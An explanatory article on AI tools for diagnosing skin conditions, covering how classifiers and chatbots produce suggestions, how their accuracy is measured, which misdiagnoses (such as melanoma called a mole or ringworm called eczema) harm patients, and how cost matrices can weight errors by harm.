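# AI diagnosis of skin conditions: confusion between similar conditions and safety in clinical use

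## What do AI skin-diagnosis tools do, and how are they checked?

AI skin-diagnosis tools are computer programs that take a photograph or other measurement of the skin and suggest the name of a condition, a short list of possible conditions, or whether a doctor should look further. Interest in them comes largely from a shortage of specialists. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases*, put the number of people with a skin condition at any one time at 1.9 billion. They cite studies in which general practitioners reached the right diagnosis in 24 to 70 percent of cases, compared with 77 to 96 percent for dermatologists. Kawahara and Hamarneh (2019), in *Visual Diagnosis of Dermatological Disorders*, count at least 3,000 varieties of skin disease, but most tools cover a few dozen at best.

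In 2017, Esteva and colleagues reported that a single neural network trained on 129,450 clinical images classified skin cancer as well as board-certified dermatologists across 2,032 disease categories. Ivanovic, Popa and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* that this result galvanised the field. Liu and colleagues describe the task more narrowly, as telling malignant from benign growths in photographs. In *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 prospective studies and also found that AI and dermatologists performed about equally well, though the body of evidence was small and had a high risk of bias.

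### The conditions that matter most here

Four groups of disease come up often in this field. One is named after keratinocytes, the cells that make up most of the outer layer of skin.

| Group | Condition | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Moles and melanoma | Mole (melanocytic nevus) | Benign growth of pigment cells, usually symmetrical in colour and structure |
| | Atypical mole | Benign, but irregular enough to resemble an early melanoma |
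| | Melanoma | Cancer of the pigment cells and the skin cancer most likely to kill; simple surgery can cure it early on |
| Keratinocyte growths and cancers | Seborrheic keratosis | Benign, wart-like growth, common in older people |
| | Actinic keratosis | Scaly patch on sun-damaged skin that may progress to squamous cell carcinoma |
| | Bowen's disease (intraepidermal carcinoma) | Squamous cell carcinoma that has not yet grown below the outer layer |
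| | Squamous cell carcinoma | Invasive cancer; a minority recur or spread |
| | Basal cell carcinoma | Common cancer that rarely spreads but destroys nearby tissue if nobody treats it |
| Eczema and psoriasis | Eczema | Itchy inflammation, often with blurred edges |
| | Contact dermatitis | Eczema from something that touches the skin, through allergy or irritation |
| | Psoriasis | Long-lasting inflammatory disease with thick, scaly patches |
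| Infections | Ringworm (tinea) | Fungal infection with scaly, often ring-shaped patches |
| | Syphilis | Sexually transmitted bacterial infection whose sores and rashes resemble many other diseases |

Skin conditions can be similar because they belong to the same disease family or because they look alike. Moles and melanomas both arise from pigment cells, so calling a melanoma a mole is a related-but-wrong diagnosis, meaning one that names a different condition from the same disease family. A look-alike pair is two conditions that are hard to tell apart by eye, whether or not they share a cause. Eczema and ringworm, for example, have unrelated causes, but both can appear as red, scaly patches. Some look-alike pairs include conditions from different families in the table. An inflamed form of benign keratosis can mimic melanoma so well that doctors often cut it out to be sure, according to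 Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*.

### Kinds of tool

Many of the best-studied tools analyse dermoscopy images, which are taken through a lit magnifying device that cuts surface glare and shows colours and structures below the skin's surface. A dermoscopy classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 images that many developers use for training, has seven: moles, melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, benign keratoses, actinic keratosis together with Bowen's disease, dermatofibroma (a harmless firm nodule), and growths or bleeding of blood vessels. Tschandl and colleagues report that these classes cover more than 95 percent of the pigmented lesions at the two clinics, in Austria and Australia, that supplied the images. They left out lesions with no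 pigment, which include some melanomas.

Dermoscopy needs special equipment and suits single spots better than rashes, so other models use ordinary photographs. Liu and colleagues built one that also uses up to 45 facts about the patient, such as age and medical history. It gives a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the skin problem. The model covers 26 conditions, which make up roughly 80 percent of the skin cases in primary care.

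General chatbots can now read images as well, and anyone can upload a photograph to one. *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 656 photographs of lesions with a biopsy result. The prompt told the chatbot to act as a dermatology diagnostic assistant and to "List the top 3 most likely diagnoses in order of probability." Neither chatbot declined to answer any of the 5,248 submissions.

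A few devices do not use photographs. DermaSensor is a handheld probe that shines white light from a xenon lamp into a lesion and measures how much is reflected at each wavelength. Its algorithm uses 47 wavelengths between 360 and 810 nanometres, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc* (2024). The screen then shows "Monitor" or "Investigate Further" but does not name a disease. An "Investigate Further" result includes a score from 1 to 10 for how closely the signal resembles that of malignant tissue. The device is intended for doctors who are not dermatologists to use on lesions they already find suspicious.

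### From pixels to a suggestion

To a computer, an 800-by-600-pixel dermoscopy photograph of a dark spot is a grid of 480,000 points with three colour values each, about 1.4 million numbers. Some tools check that the picture is usable before analysing it. In a London hospital trial reported in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024), separate software screened out images that were blurred, dark or not dermoscopic.

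The numbers then pass into a neural network, usually a convolutional one, which slides small numerical filters across the grid. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a dot, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. A newer design, the vision transformer, cuts the picture into patches and compares each patch with all the others. Górecki, Tatka and Brusey (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*, think this design is better suited to features of the whole lesion, such as symmetry. Both designs learn their settings during training, when software compares the network's output with the recorded diagnosis for thousands of images and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

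When a model also uses the patient's history, a second, smaller network processes it, and the model combines the result with the image analysis. In Liu and colleagues' system, the facts that made the most difference were the kind of problem the patient reported, a history of psoriasis, and how long the problem had lasted. Extra photographs also helped, up to about five.

The last layer gives each condition on the list a score, *z*. A standard formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

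*p*(condition *j*) = e^(*z_j*) / (sum of e^(*z_k*) over every condition *k* on the list)

Developers treat these numbers as probabilities, but separate testing is needed to find out whether answers scored 0.8 are right eight times in ten. Because the formula makes the numbers add up to 1, a photograph of a disease that isn't on the list still produces an answer from the list, unless the developers have added a class for everything else.

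Suppose the dark spot comes out as mole 0.60, melanoma 0.25, benign keratosis 0.10, with the remaining 0.05 spread over the other four classes. What the user sees now depends on a design decision:

- A tool that reports the likeliest label returns "mole".
- A tool that reports a ranked list of three returns mole, melanoma, benign keratosis.
- A tool that refers any lesion with a melanoma probability above 0.10 returns "refer urgently".

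The network does the same computation each time, but one of the three answers could send a patient with melanoma home. Britain's National Health Service uses DERM, the tool in the London trial, to sort suspected skin cancers. As a precaution, DERM returns melanoma if a lesion could be either a basal cell carcinoma or a melanoma.

Chatbots skip the last steps because they have no fixed list of conditions and no layer that scores each one. Users therefore have to rely on the order in which a chatbot names the conditions instead of probabilities, and the same picture can produce a different list on a second try.

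### What counts as the right answer

To test a tool's accuracy, researchers need a reference standard, the diagnosis they accept as true. For suspected cancer, this normally comes from a biopsy, in which a doctor removes some or all of the lesion and a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope. The pathologist's diagnosis is still a human judgement, and experts can disagree. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025), eight expert pathologists reviewed 792 suspicious lesions, and all eight agreed on only 53.5 percent. Tschandl and colleagues left cases with doubtful pathology reports out of HAM10000. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the cases easier to diagnose than those in a clinic, which include doubtful ones.

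Biopsy is also invasive. Kawahara and Hamarneh cite a study in which 29 percent of patients had complications, mainly infections. Doctors therefore avoid it when a lesion looks plainly harmless. One substitute is follow-up. In the HAM10000 dataset, a mole counted as benign if it did not change over three visits or a year and a half. A melanoma that grows slowly enough could therefore be labelled benign.

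The other common substitute is expert opinion. The HAM10000 researchers accepted a clear benign diagnosis only if two of them reached it independently, and Liu and colleagues used a panel of three dermatologists for each test case. Expert opinion is often the best check available for rashes, since few patients with eczema have a biopsy. But the panel worked from photographs and notes, as the model did. If a case of ringworm looks just like eczema in the photographs, both may diagnose eczema, and the model's wrong answer is then scored as correct.

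Most cancer studies mix these standards, which can hide missed cancers. In all nine studies covered by the 2026 review *How good are artificial intelligence tools at identifying benign skin lesions?*, with 43,422 lesions in total, doctors biopsied the suspicious lesions and judged the others benign by eye. Marsden and colleagues had tissue results for 240 of their 789 lesions. A melanoma that looked harmless to both the dermatologist and the software would be recorded as a benign lesion that the tool had correctly cleared. Such errors make sensitivity look better than it is, and nobody can say by how much without biopsies or long follow-up of the lesions that looked harmless.

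### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Suppose general practitioners refer 1,000 suspicious lesions and 65 are cancers, in line with the 6.5 percent of urgent UK referrals that led to a skin cancer diagnosis in 2019/20, according to Marsden and colleagues. Suppose also that an AI tool catches 91 percent of the cancers and clears 83 percent of the other lesions, close to DERM's results in their trial.

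| | Tool flags it | Tool clears it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 59 | 6 | 65 |
| No cancer | 159 | 776 | 935 |
| Total | 218 | 782 | 1,000 |

The top row of the table gives sensitivity, the share of cancers that the tool flags (59 of 65, or 91 percent). The row below gives specificity, the share of lesions without cancer that the tool clears (776 of 935, or 83 percent). The columns show how likely a patient's result is to be correct. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged lesions that are cancers (59 of 218, or 27 percent), and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared lesions that are free of cancer (776 of 782, or 99.2 percent).

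Now keep the tool as it is and change only the share of cancers among the lesions.

| Cancers per 1,000 lesions | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 168 | 5% | 99.9% |
| 65 | 59 | 6 | 159 | 27% | 99.2% |
| 200 | 182 | 18 | 136 | 57% | 97.4% |

The share of alarms that are false falls from nineteen in twenty where cancer is rare to less than half where it is common, but in that second setting the tool also misses eighteen cancers for every thousand lesions. A predictive value from a specialist clinic is therefore a poor guide to that of a phone app for worried members of the public. Sensitivity and specificity do not depend directly on the share of cancers, but they also change with the mix of easy and hard cases.

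A high negative predictive value can be misleading. With 65 cancers per 1,000 lesions, a tool that labeled every lesion non-cancerous would have a negative predictive value of 93.5 percent.

Raising the cut-off score for a positive result increases specificity but can lower sensitivity. Jaklitsch, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective evaluation of an AI-enabled elastic scattering spectroscopy device*, tested DermaSensor on 150 lesions that patients themselves had noticed, 22 of which were cancers. The device flagged all 22 cancers but also 116 of the 128 other lesions, for a specificity of 9.4 percent. Counting only scores of 7 or more as positive raised specificity to 67.2 percent but missed three cancers, including one of the three melanomas.

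Sensitivity also depends on what a study counts as correct. Marsden and colleagues grouped all cancers together, so a squamous cell carcinoma that DERM labelled as basal cell carcinoma counted as correct. That is reasonable for deciding whether to refer a patient, but it means the sensitivity of 91 percent doesn't measure how often the tool named the right disease.

### Top-1 and top-k accuracy

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which a tool's first suggestion matches the reference standard, and top-k accuracy is the share in which any of its first *k* suggestions does. Liu and colleagues' system had a top-1 accuracy of 71 percent and a top-3 accuracy of 93 percent.

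A longer list of suggested conditions can only raise a tool's accuracy score, but it also gives the user more conditions to rule out. *Using deep learning systems for diagnosing common skin lesions in sexual health* (2025) describes a model for 33 genital and anal conditions. On new patients, the model's first suggestion was correct 52.1 percent of the time. The correct condition was among its first three suggestions 73.8 percent of the time and among its first five 89.9 percent of the time. When advice on how soon to seek care drew on all five suggestions, it caught every urgent case, such as syphilis, but only 59.5 percent of its urgent warnings were right. Advice based on the first suggestion alone was right 80.5 percent of the time and caught 85 percent of the urgent cases.

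Common conditions dominate these averages. Moles account for 6,705 of the 10,015 images in HAM10000, so a program that answered "mole" every time would have a top-1 accuracy of 67 percent and would miss all 1,113 images of melanoma. One remedy is to calculate sensitivity for each condition and then average the results. By that measure, Liu and colleagues' system drops from 71 percent to 60 percent.

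Studies also differ on what counts as a match. Bhagwat and colleagues merged subtypes within six families, so any kind of benign mole was a correct answer for any other. Liu and colleagues gave no partial credit, so "contact dermatitis" was a wrong answer for allergic contact dermatitis, because the broader term also covers the irritant form, which has a different cause and needs different tests and treatment.

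## When does a related but wrong diagnosis harm the patient?

Whether a wrong but related diagnosis deserves partial credit depends on how the two conditions are related. They can look alike, belong to the same disease family or need the same treatment, and a pair can share one of these without the others. Ringworm and eczema look alike, but the usual cream for eczema makes ringworm worse. A flesh-coloured mole and a black melanoma belong to the same family and look quite different. A mole and a seborrheic keratosis grow from different cells, yet a doctor who is sure of either one leaves it alone.

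An outright error, such as chickenpox for a melanoma, has no useful clinical connection to the true condition, so a doctor learns nothing about the lesion from it. Many wrong suggestions fall between an outright error and a related but wrong diagnosis. For example, eczema is in the wrong family for a case of ringworm, but both can cause a red, scaly rash, and a doctor who sees such a rash should consider both.

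Harm depends more directly on whether the wrong and correct diagnoses call for different management, such as discharge and biopsy, than on whether they belong to the same family. The table sorts some common errors by family and by management.

| | Same management | Different management |
|---|---|---|
| Related | One common form of eczema named as another | Melanoma named as a mole; squamous cell carcinoma named as actinic keratosis |
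| Unrelated | Seborrheic keratosis named as a mole; early skin lymphoma named as eczema, if the patient gets only steroid cream | Ringworm named as eczema; leg inflammation from poor circulation named as cellulitis, a bacterial infection of the deeper skin; skin lymphoma named as eczema, if the patient gets a drug that suppresses the immune system |

Steroid cream calms most forms of eczema, but a patient whose eczema comes from a contact allergy also has to find and avoid the cause.

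### Two arguments about related errors

One view is that related errors are safer, because conditions in the same disease family often share a treatment and the patient gets roughly the right care despite the wrong name. *SkinFlow* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model that names skin conditions in free text, calls a diagnosis from the right family "far more valuable than a semantically distant misclassification". The opposite view is that related errors are more dangerous, because they are believable and people are less likely to check them. Some of the most important differences in management are also between conditions in the same family, such as moles and melanoma.

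The marking scheme in *SkinFlow* relies less on disease family than that quotation suggests. It accepts a broader name for the true disease only if the name still points to a workable treatment, and it marks another condition in the same family as wrong. It puts errors that cross from malignant to benign, or from infectious to non-infectious, in a separate safety-critical class. However, the published results are plain percentages of correct answers, so calling a melanoma a mole lowers a model's score no more than giving no answer.

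In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) studied DERM at a hospital in north-west England. They measured how often its diagnosis matched exactly and, more loosely, how often it was of the correct lineage. Suggesting melanoma for a harmless mole counted as the correct lineage, and so did suggesting Bowen's disease for an invasive squamous cell carcinoma. The first error can lead to unnecessary surgery, and the second to too little treatment for a cancer.

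### Melanoma named as something harmless

Garbe, Keim and colleagues (2026), in *Years of life lost in patients with a false-negative diagnosis*, used a German cancer registry to follow 9,063 people with melanoma, 206 of whom had first received a benign diagnosis. The correct diagnosis came a median of 24 months later, when the typical tumour was 2.11 millimetres thick, compared with 0.89 millimetres in the other patients. Ten-year survival, counting only deaths from melanoma, was 62 percent in the misdiagnosed group and 85 percent in the rest. The researchers estimated that the misdiagnosed patients lost an average of 8.2 years of life, or 6.9 years by a second method.

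In the 206 cases, doctors in the clinic mostly mistook melanoma for unrelated conditions, while pathologists mostly mistook it for related ones. In 106 cases, a doctor examined the lesion and did not take a biopsy. The most common wrong diagnoses were fungal infection and common wart, neither of which involves pigment cells. More than half of these 106 melanomas were on the hands or feet, often under a nail. In the other 100 cases, a doctor removed tissue but the pathologist read it as benign. Where the files recorded the details, 77 percent of the pathologists' wrong diagnoses were moles or variants of moles.

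The patients with laboratory errors waited longer for the right diagnosis, a median of 29 months against 19. They also lost slightly more years of life, 10.8 against 8.8 after adjustment for age, sex and tumour site, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. If related errors were safer, these patients should have done better.

The comparison is biased in both directions. Laboratory errors are discovered only when the cancer returns or spreads, so a melanoma that a pathologist called a mole but a surgeon removed completely is never counted. That makes laboratory errors look worse than they are. But these patients had already had at least part of the tumour removed, which should have helped them. The registry data can't show which kind of error is worse, but they contain no evidence that a related but wrong diagnosis protected anyone.

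Melanomas can also be mistaken for seborrheic keratoses. *Morphologic Mimickers of Seborrheic Keratoses* collects studies of growths that doctors had diagnosed as seborrheic keratoses and sent to a laboratory. In the largest series it cites, 0.66 percent were melanomas, and in another, 1.4 percent were Bowen's disease. We can infer little from these rates about growths that are never sent to a laboratory. Doctors often freeze or burn off a seborrheic keratosis, and Kerouach, Hali and colleagues (2022), in *Verrucous Melanoma of the Scalp Initially Misdiagnosed as Seborrheic Keratosis*, warn that doing this to a melanoma may make it worse and delay the diagnosis. Freezing or burning can also destroy the tissue that a pathologist would need.

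### Squamous cell carcinoma named as actinic keratosis

Many specialists regard actinic keratosis and squamous cell carcinoma as stages of one disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Dermoscopy of Actinic Keratosis* reports that 60 to 80 percent of squamous cell carcinomas arise from actinic keratoses. Estimates of how many keratoses progress each year range from 0.025 percent to 20 percent, which is too wide a range to be useful. Their treatments differ sharply. Doctors freeze or scrape off an actinic keratosis or prescribe a cream, as *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Dermatologic Screening* describes, whereas an invasive carcinoma usually needs surgery.

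A small biopsy can also miss cancer. *Relationship between actinic keratosis and malignant skin lesions on the eyelid* compared punch biopsies, which take a narrow core of skin, with tissue later removed surgically from the same place. Of 42 lesions that showed only actinic keratosis on punch biopsy, 10 had squamous cell carcinoma in the surgical specimen and 12 had basal cell carcinoma. The patient's age and the lesion's size and duration did not reliably distinguish the cancers from the rest. Surgeons had chosen to remove these lesions, so hidden cancers are probably much less common among ordinary scaly patches on a forehead or hand.

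The harm then depends on how the clinic acts on the label. In Earnshaw and colleagues' study, DERM labelled three cancers as actinic keratosis. The patients still saw a dermatologist, but another clinic might have put them at the back of the queue.

### Ringworm named as eczema

Steroid cream relieves eczema by reducing the immune response in the skin. When the cream is used on ringworm, the same effect lets the fungus spread and makes the rash harder to recognise, because it no longer forms a clear ring. Doctors call the result tinea incognita. *Updates on Tinea Incognita* (Ghaderi, Tamimi and colleagues, 2023) describes how it can mimic many other skin diseases.

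Gold, Caplan and colleagues (2024) write in *Clotrimazole-Betamethasone Dipropionate Prescribing for Nonfungal Skin Conditions* that doctors can't reliably tell fungal rashes from eczema by eye. At a conference in 2016, researchers showed dermatologists 13 photographs and asked whether each showed a fungal infection. The audience reached 75 percent accuracy on only four, Dermatology Times reported. Real patients are easier to diagnose in one respect, because a doctor can scrape off some scale and look at it under a microscope. *When Steroids Backfire* calls such testing simple and affordable.

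Patients who don't get that test can wait a long time for the right diagnosis. *Clinical Course, Antifungal Susceptibility, and Genomic Sequencing of Trichophyton indotineae* (Caplan, Todd and colleagues, 2024) describes 11 people in New York whose ringworm took a median of 10 months to diagnose. Six of them had used medium- or high-strength steroids first. Their fungus often resists the standard drug and is still unfamiliar to many doctors, so ordinary ringworm is probably recognised sooner. Steroids can also thin the skin and leave it open to bacterial infection (*Tinea Incognito*). Most of this harm is temporary or treatable, so missing ringworm is far less serious than missing melanoma, even though both errors change how the patient is managed.

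Parents can also mistake one skin condition for another. *Parental Misidentification and Potential Mismanagement of Dermatophytosis* (Gold, Lutfy and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 306 American mothers, in which 17 percent said they would put an over-the-counter steroid cream on ringworm. More of them identified the rash of early Lyme disease as ringworm (63 percent) than correctly identified ringworm itself (47 percent). Lyme disease needs antibiotics, so an antifungal cream would leave it untreated. About 8 percent said they would ask ChatGPT or another AI service what to do.

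Chatbots can also make this kind of error. In *As AI Adoption Grows, Dermatologists Navigate Patient Misinformation* (Dermatology Times, 2026), the dermatologist Roman Bronfenbrenner described a patient who arrived with a Gemini printout that diagnosed eczema and recommended steroids. The patient had shingles, a viral infection, and went home with an antiviral. Antivirals work best in the first few days of the rash, so trusting the printout could have delayed treatment past that point.

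### Skin lymphoma named as eczema

Mycosis fungoides is a cancer of immune cells in the skin and, despite its name, not a fungal infection. In its early stages it causes red, scaly patches like those of eczema or psoriasis. The median time from first symptoms to diagnosis is three to four years, according to *Mycosis Fungoides, Sézary Syndrome, and Cutaneous B‐Cell Lymphomas* (2025), and diagnosis has taken more than four decades in some patients.

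Mistaking early mycosis fungoides for eczema often does little damage, even when it causes a delay that would be disastrous in melanoma. Miyagaki (2021) points out in *Diagnosis of Early Mycosis Fungoides* that the early disease can last for many years without shortening life. Its early treatments include steroid creams and light therapy, which doctors also use for eczema, according to *Mycosis fungoides with Psoriasiform plaques*, so a misdiagnosed patient may get much the same care. The danger comes when the supposed eczema doesn't clear and the doctor prescribes stronger drugs. Miyagaki warns that immunosuppressants given in error can be fatal.

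This can happen with dupilumab, an injected antibody for moderate to severe eczema, although it acts on a narrower part of the immune system than older immunosuppressants. Amatore, Neildez and colleagues (2026), in *Cutaneous T‐cell lymphomas and dupilumab for atopic dermatitis*, gathered reports of 547 patients, nearly all with skin lymphoma found during treatment. Eczema was the reason for the prescription in 95 percent of the cases where a reason was reported. The lymphoma diagnosis came an average of 11.5 months after the first dose. Of 135 patients with a recorded stage, 47 percent had advanced disease, and 8 of the 63 with follow-up had died. Pathologists re-examined biopsies taken from 33 patients before they started the drug, and five already showed lymphoma.

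Severe cases are more likely to reach a journal, so these proportions probably overstate the danger. It is also unclear how much, if at all, dupilumab contributed to the lymphomas. Amatore and colleagues cite cohort studies in which lymphoma was more common among patients on the drug, but Kridin, Bieber and colleagues found no such link in a large cohort (*Dupilumab treatment is not associated with changes in lymphoma risk*, 2026). If the drug doesn't cause lymphoma, more of these patients presumably had it from the start and were misdiagnosed with eczema. The French and Belgian experts who reviewed the evidence with Amatore recommend particular care, including biopsy, when eczema first appears after the age of 40 or looks unusual.

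### Leg inflammation named as cellulitis

In stasis dermatitis, poor circulation in the veins can leave the lower leg red, swollen and scaly. Cellulitis also makes the leg red and swollen, but it is caused by bacteria and needs antibiotics. No single test distinguishes the two. *Misdiagnosis of Uncomplicated Cellulitis* (Nightingale, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) combined nine studies in which a second clinician re-examined patients within two weeks. Overall, 41 percent of the cellulitis diagnoses were wrong, but the rate in individual studies ranged from 19 to 83 percent, so the average is only a rough guide. Stasis dermatitis, other eczema and swelling from excess fluid accounted for just over half of the errors.

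At one American hospital, 79 of 259 patients admitted with a diagnosis of cellulitis in the leg had something else. *Costs and Consequences Associated With Misdiagnosed Lower Extremity Cellulitis* (2017) examined the 52 who had been admitted mainly for the supposed cellulitis. Of these, 44 didn't need to be in hospital and 48 received unnecessary antibiotics. The researchers estimated that, across the United States, such misdiagnoses lead to 50,000 to 130,000 needless admissions a year and more than 9,000 infections caught in hospital. These national figures depend heavily on one hospital's error rate, but they show how a common mistake can do a great deal of harm even if it rarely kills.

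In a second meta-analysis, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, about a third of the patients wrongly diagnosed with cellulitis had another kind of infection, such as an abscess or an infected bone, so the diagnosis was wrong but related. The antibiotics for these infections overlap with those for cellulitis, but many abscesses also need draining, and a bone infection takes much longer to treat. Mistaking cellulitis for dermatitis is even riskier for the individual patient, because untreated cellulitis can lead to sepsis (*Demonstrating the benefit of a cellulitis-specific patient reported outcome measure*).

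### When a harmless growth is called cancer

A patient wrongly diagnosed with melanoma may have surgery, a scar and years of check-ups. Garbe and colleagues count harm more narrowly, writing that a false diagnosis of melanoma causes worry but has "no negative consequences for the course of the disease". When a doctor mistakes actinic keratosis for squamous cell carcinoma, the patient can also have an operation with local complications, according to *Clinico-Pathologic Profile of a Cohort of Patients with Actinic Keratosis* (2025).

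False melanoma diagnoses are also hard to discover. If a pathologist mistakes a harmless mole for a melanoma, a surgeon removes it, the patient stays well, and everyone can reasonably credit the operation. A missed melanoma eventually grows or spreads, which gives doctors a reason to revisit the first diagnosis. Published case reports and registries will therefore contain many more missed cancers than false cancer diagnoses, whichever error is more common.

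A missed melanoma is usually far worse for the patient than an unnecessary biopsy, but false alarms affect many more people. In the earlier example of 1,000 referrals, there were more than 25 false alarms for every missed cancer.

### What decides the harm

The claim that confusing related conditions is safer holds up reasonably well within the eczema family, because those conditions share a treatment. Mistaking a mole for a seborrheic keratosis is just as safe, even though the two are unrelated. Among growths, the claim that confusing related conditions is more dangerous holds up better, because moles and melanoma belong to the same family. Neither claim helps much with ringworm, shingles or cellulitis, where a plausible but unrelated diagnosis leads to the wrong treatment.

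How believable a wrong diagnosis is depends on the condition's appearance and the patient's circumstances, as well as on whether the two conditions belong to the same disease family. *Malignant Melanoma Misdiagnosis in the Diabetic Foot* (2026) found 20 published cases of melanoma on the feet of people with diabetes, most of which doctors had first taken for diabetic ulcers. Melanomas and ulcers belong to different families, but doctors expect foot ulcers in these patients. Earnshaw and colleagues cite evidence that AI suggestions can lead clinicians to worse decisions, so when a person reviews the AI's diagnosis, a believable error is more serious than an absurd one. If no one reviews it, an absurd diagnosis that leads to discharge does as much harm as a plausible one.

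The severity of the disease limits how much harm a wrong diagnosis can do, and how fast the disease progresses determines how much a delay matters. Even within melanoma, the link between delay and harm is not simple. Garbe and colleagues found no significant difference in years of life lost between patients who waited more than five years for the right diagnosis and those who waited less. But only 27 patients were in the longer group, and tumours that go unnoticed for that long may be the slow-growing ones.

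Whether the harm from a wrong diagnosis can be undone depends on the treatment as well as the disease. A patient wrongly given a steroid cream for ringworm can stop using it, and the right drug will usually clear the infection, but nobody can examine a growth after freezing has destroyed it.

Follow-up limits the damage only if something at the next visit reveals the mistake. Steroids can hide it by making some fungal rashes look less inflamed. They can also remove, for two to four weeks, the signs of lymphoma that a pathologist looks for. In Amatore and colleagues' review, 31 patients improved at first on dupilumab before their disease worsened. In either case, a doctor who only asks whether the rash is better could be reassured, so a skin scraping or a repeat biopsy is a better check. A melanoma labelled as a mole goes untreated, so there is no failed treatment to reveal the mistake. In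 the German registry, mistakes made in the clinic were usually corrected because the patient noticed a further change and went back.

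## How can errors be scored by the harm they do?

Accuracy, the usual score for a diagnostic tool, counts right answers and gives every wrong answer the same weight. *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) reports a classifier that mistook 10 melanomas for moles and 30 moles for melanomas. If those two numbers were swapped, accuracy would stay the same, but 30 melanomas would be mistaken for moles instead of 10.

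Accuracy can fall when a tool becomes safer. *MDSkin-Net* (2026) describes a model tested on a set of images in which 19.5 percent of the lesions were malignant. At the default cut-off of 0.5, the model caught 52.1 percent of the malignant lesions and correctly cleared 94.8 percent of the rest, for an accuracy of about 86 percent. With a lower cut-off, it could catch about 70 percent of the malignant lesions, and about 55 percent of the lesions it flagged as malignant would be. In 1,000 such images, the lower cut-off would find 34 more cancers and raise 69 more false alarms, and accuracy would drop to 83 percent. The paper proposes the model as a first filter before expert review and argues that the default setting would spare dermatologists the clearly negative cases, but at that setting the model would call nearly half of the cancers negative.

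### The cost matrix and the lowest expected cost

A cost matrix assigns a harm score to each combination of true condition and action, instead of counting all errors equally. In the simple example below, a missed melanoma scores 50 times as high as a needless biopsy.

| True condition | Discharge | Biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Seborrheic keratosis | 0 | 1 |
| Mole | 0 | 1 |
| Melanoma | 50 | 0 |

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the rule for using such a table: make the choice with the lowest expected cost. To find the expected cost of an action, multiply the probability of each condition by the cost of taking that action when the condition is present, and add up the results:

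expected cost(action) = sum over conditions of *p*(condition) × cost(condition, action)

Suppose a model gives a dark, waxy spot a probability of 0.60 for seborrheic keratosis, 0.25 for mole and 0.15 for melanoma. The likeliest label is seborrheic keratosis, so a tool that reports only that label points to discharge. The expected costs point the other way:

- Discharge: 0.60 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 50 = 7.5
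- Biopsy: 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85

The two actions cost the same when 50 × *p* = 1 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of melanoma. That gives *p* = 1/51, or about 2 percent, and above this threshold biopsy is the better choice. In general:

threshold = cost of a needless biopsy / (cost of a needless biopsy + cost of a missed melanoma)

This assumes that 15 in 100 lesions given a melanoma probability of 0.15 are in fact melanomas. If the true figure were 1 in 100, discharge would do less harm on average.

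Doctors reached the same idea separately. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) traces it in medicine to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who published their threshold approach to clinical decisions in 1980. The same paper points out that if every mix-up needs its own penalty, the number of penalties grows with the square of the number of conditions. A model with 26 conditions can make 650 mix-ups. With actions for columns, as in the table above, the same model needs only 52 entries, and there is no penalty for confusing two conditions that a doctor would treat alike.

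Only the ratio of the numbers matters, not their size. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that this is why researchers can usually set the harm of a correct decision to zero. A biopsy that finds a melanoma still hurts and leaves a scar, but giving every biopsy a harm score of 1, including those that find cancer, would move the threshold only from 1/51 to 1/50.

Costs can also score a whole test. Applied to the *MDSkin-Net* figures, they give the totals below, with biopsy of every lesion for comparison.

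| Policy, per 1,000 images | Cancers missed | False alarms | Total cost at 50 to 1 | Total cost at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default cut-off | 93 | 42 | 4,692 | 414 |
| Lower cut-off | 59 | 111 | 3,061 | 347 |
| Biopsy every lesion | 0 | 805 | 805 | 805 |

At 50 to 1, a clinic would do better to ignore the model and biopsy every lesion. At 4 to 1, using the model with the lower cut-off is the best of the three options. The default cut-off has the highest accuracy but is never the best option.

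### Who should set the costs?

The exact ratio hardly matters for the dark, waxy spot, because biopsy is the better choice as long as a missed melanoma is judged at least six times as harmful as a needless biopsy. Lesions with a melanoma probability of a few percent are harder, because the better choice depends on which reasonable ratio is used.

| One missed melanoma counts for | Biopsy if the probability of melanoma is above |
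|---|---|
| 4 needless biopsies | 20% |
| 19 needless biopsies | 5% |
| 49 needless biopsies | 2% |
| 99 needless biopsies | 1% |

In their PROVE-AI study, Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) took 2 to 20 percent as the relevant range of thresholds. They tested an open-source algorithm on 603 lesions that dermatologists had already decided to biopsy, 95 of which were melanomas. If the dermatologists had biopsied only the lesions above the algorithm's cut-off, they would have avoided 190 biopsies of lesions that weren't melanoma and missed three melanomas, or 63 biopsies avoided for each melanoma missed. If they had followed the choices they made themselves after seeing the scores, they would have avoided 171 such biopsies and missed four melanomas, or 43 avoided for each one missed.

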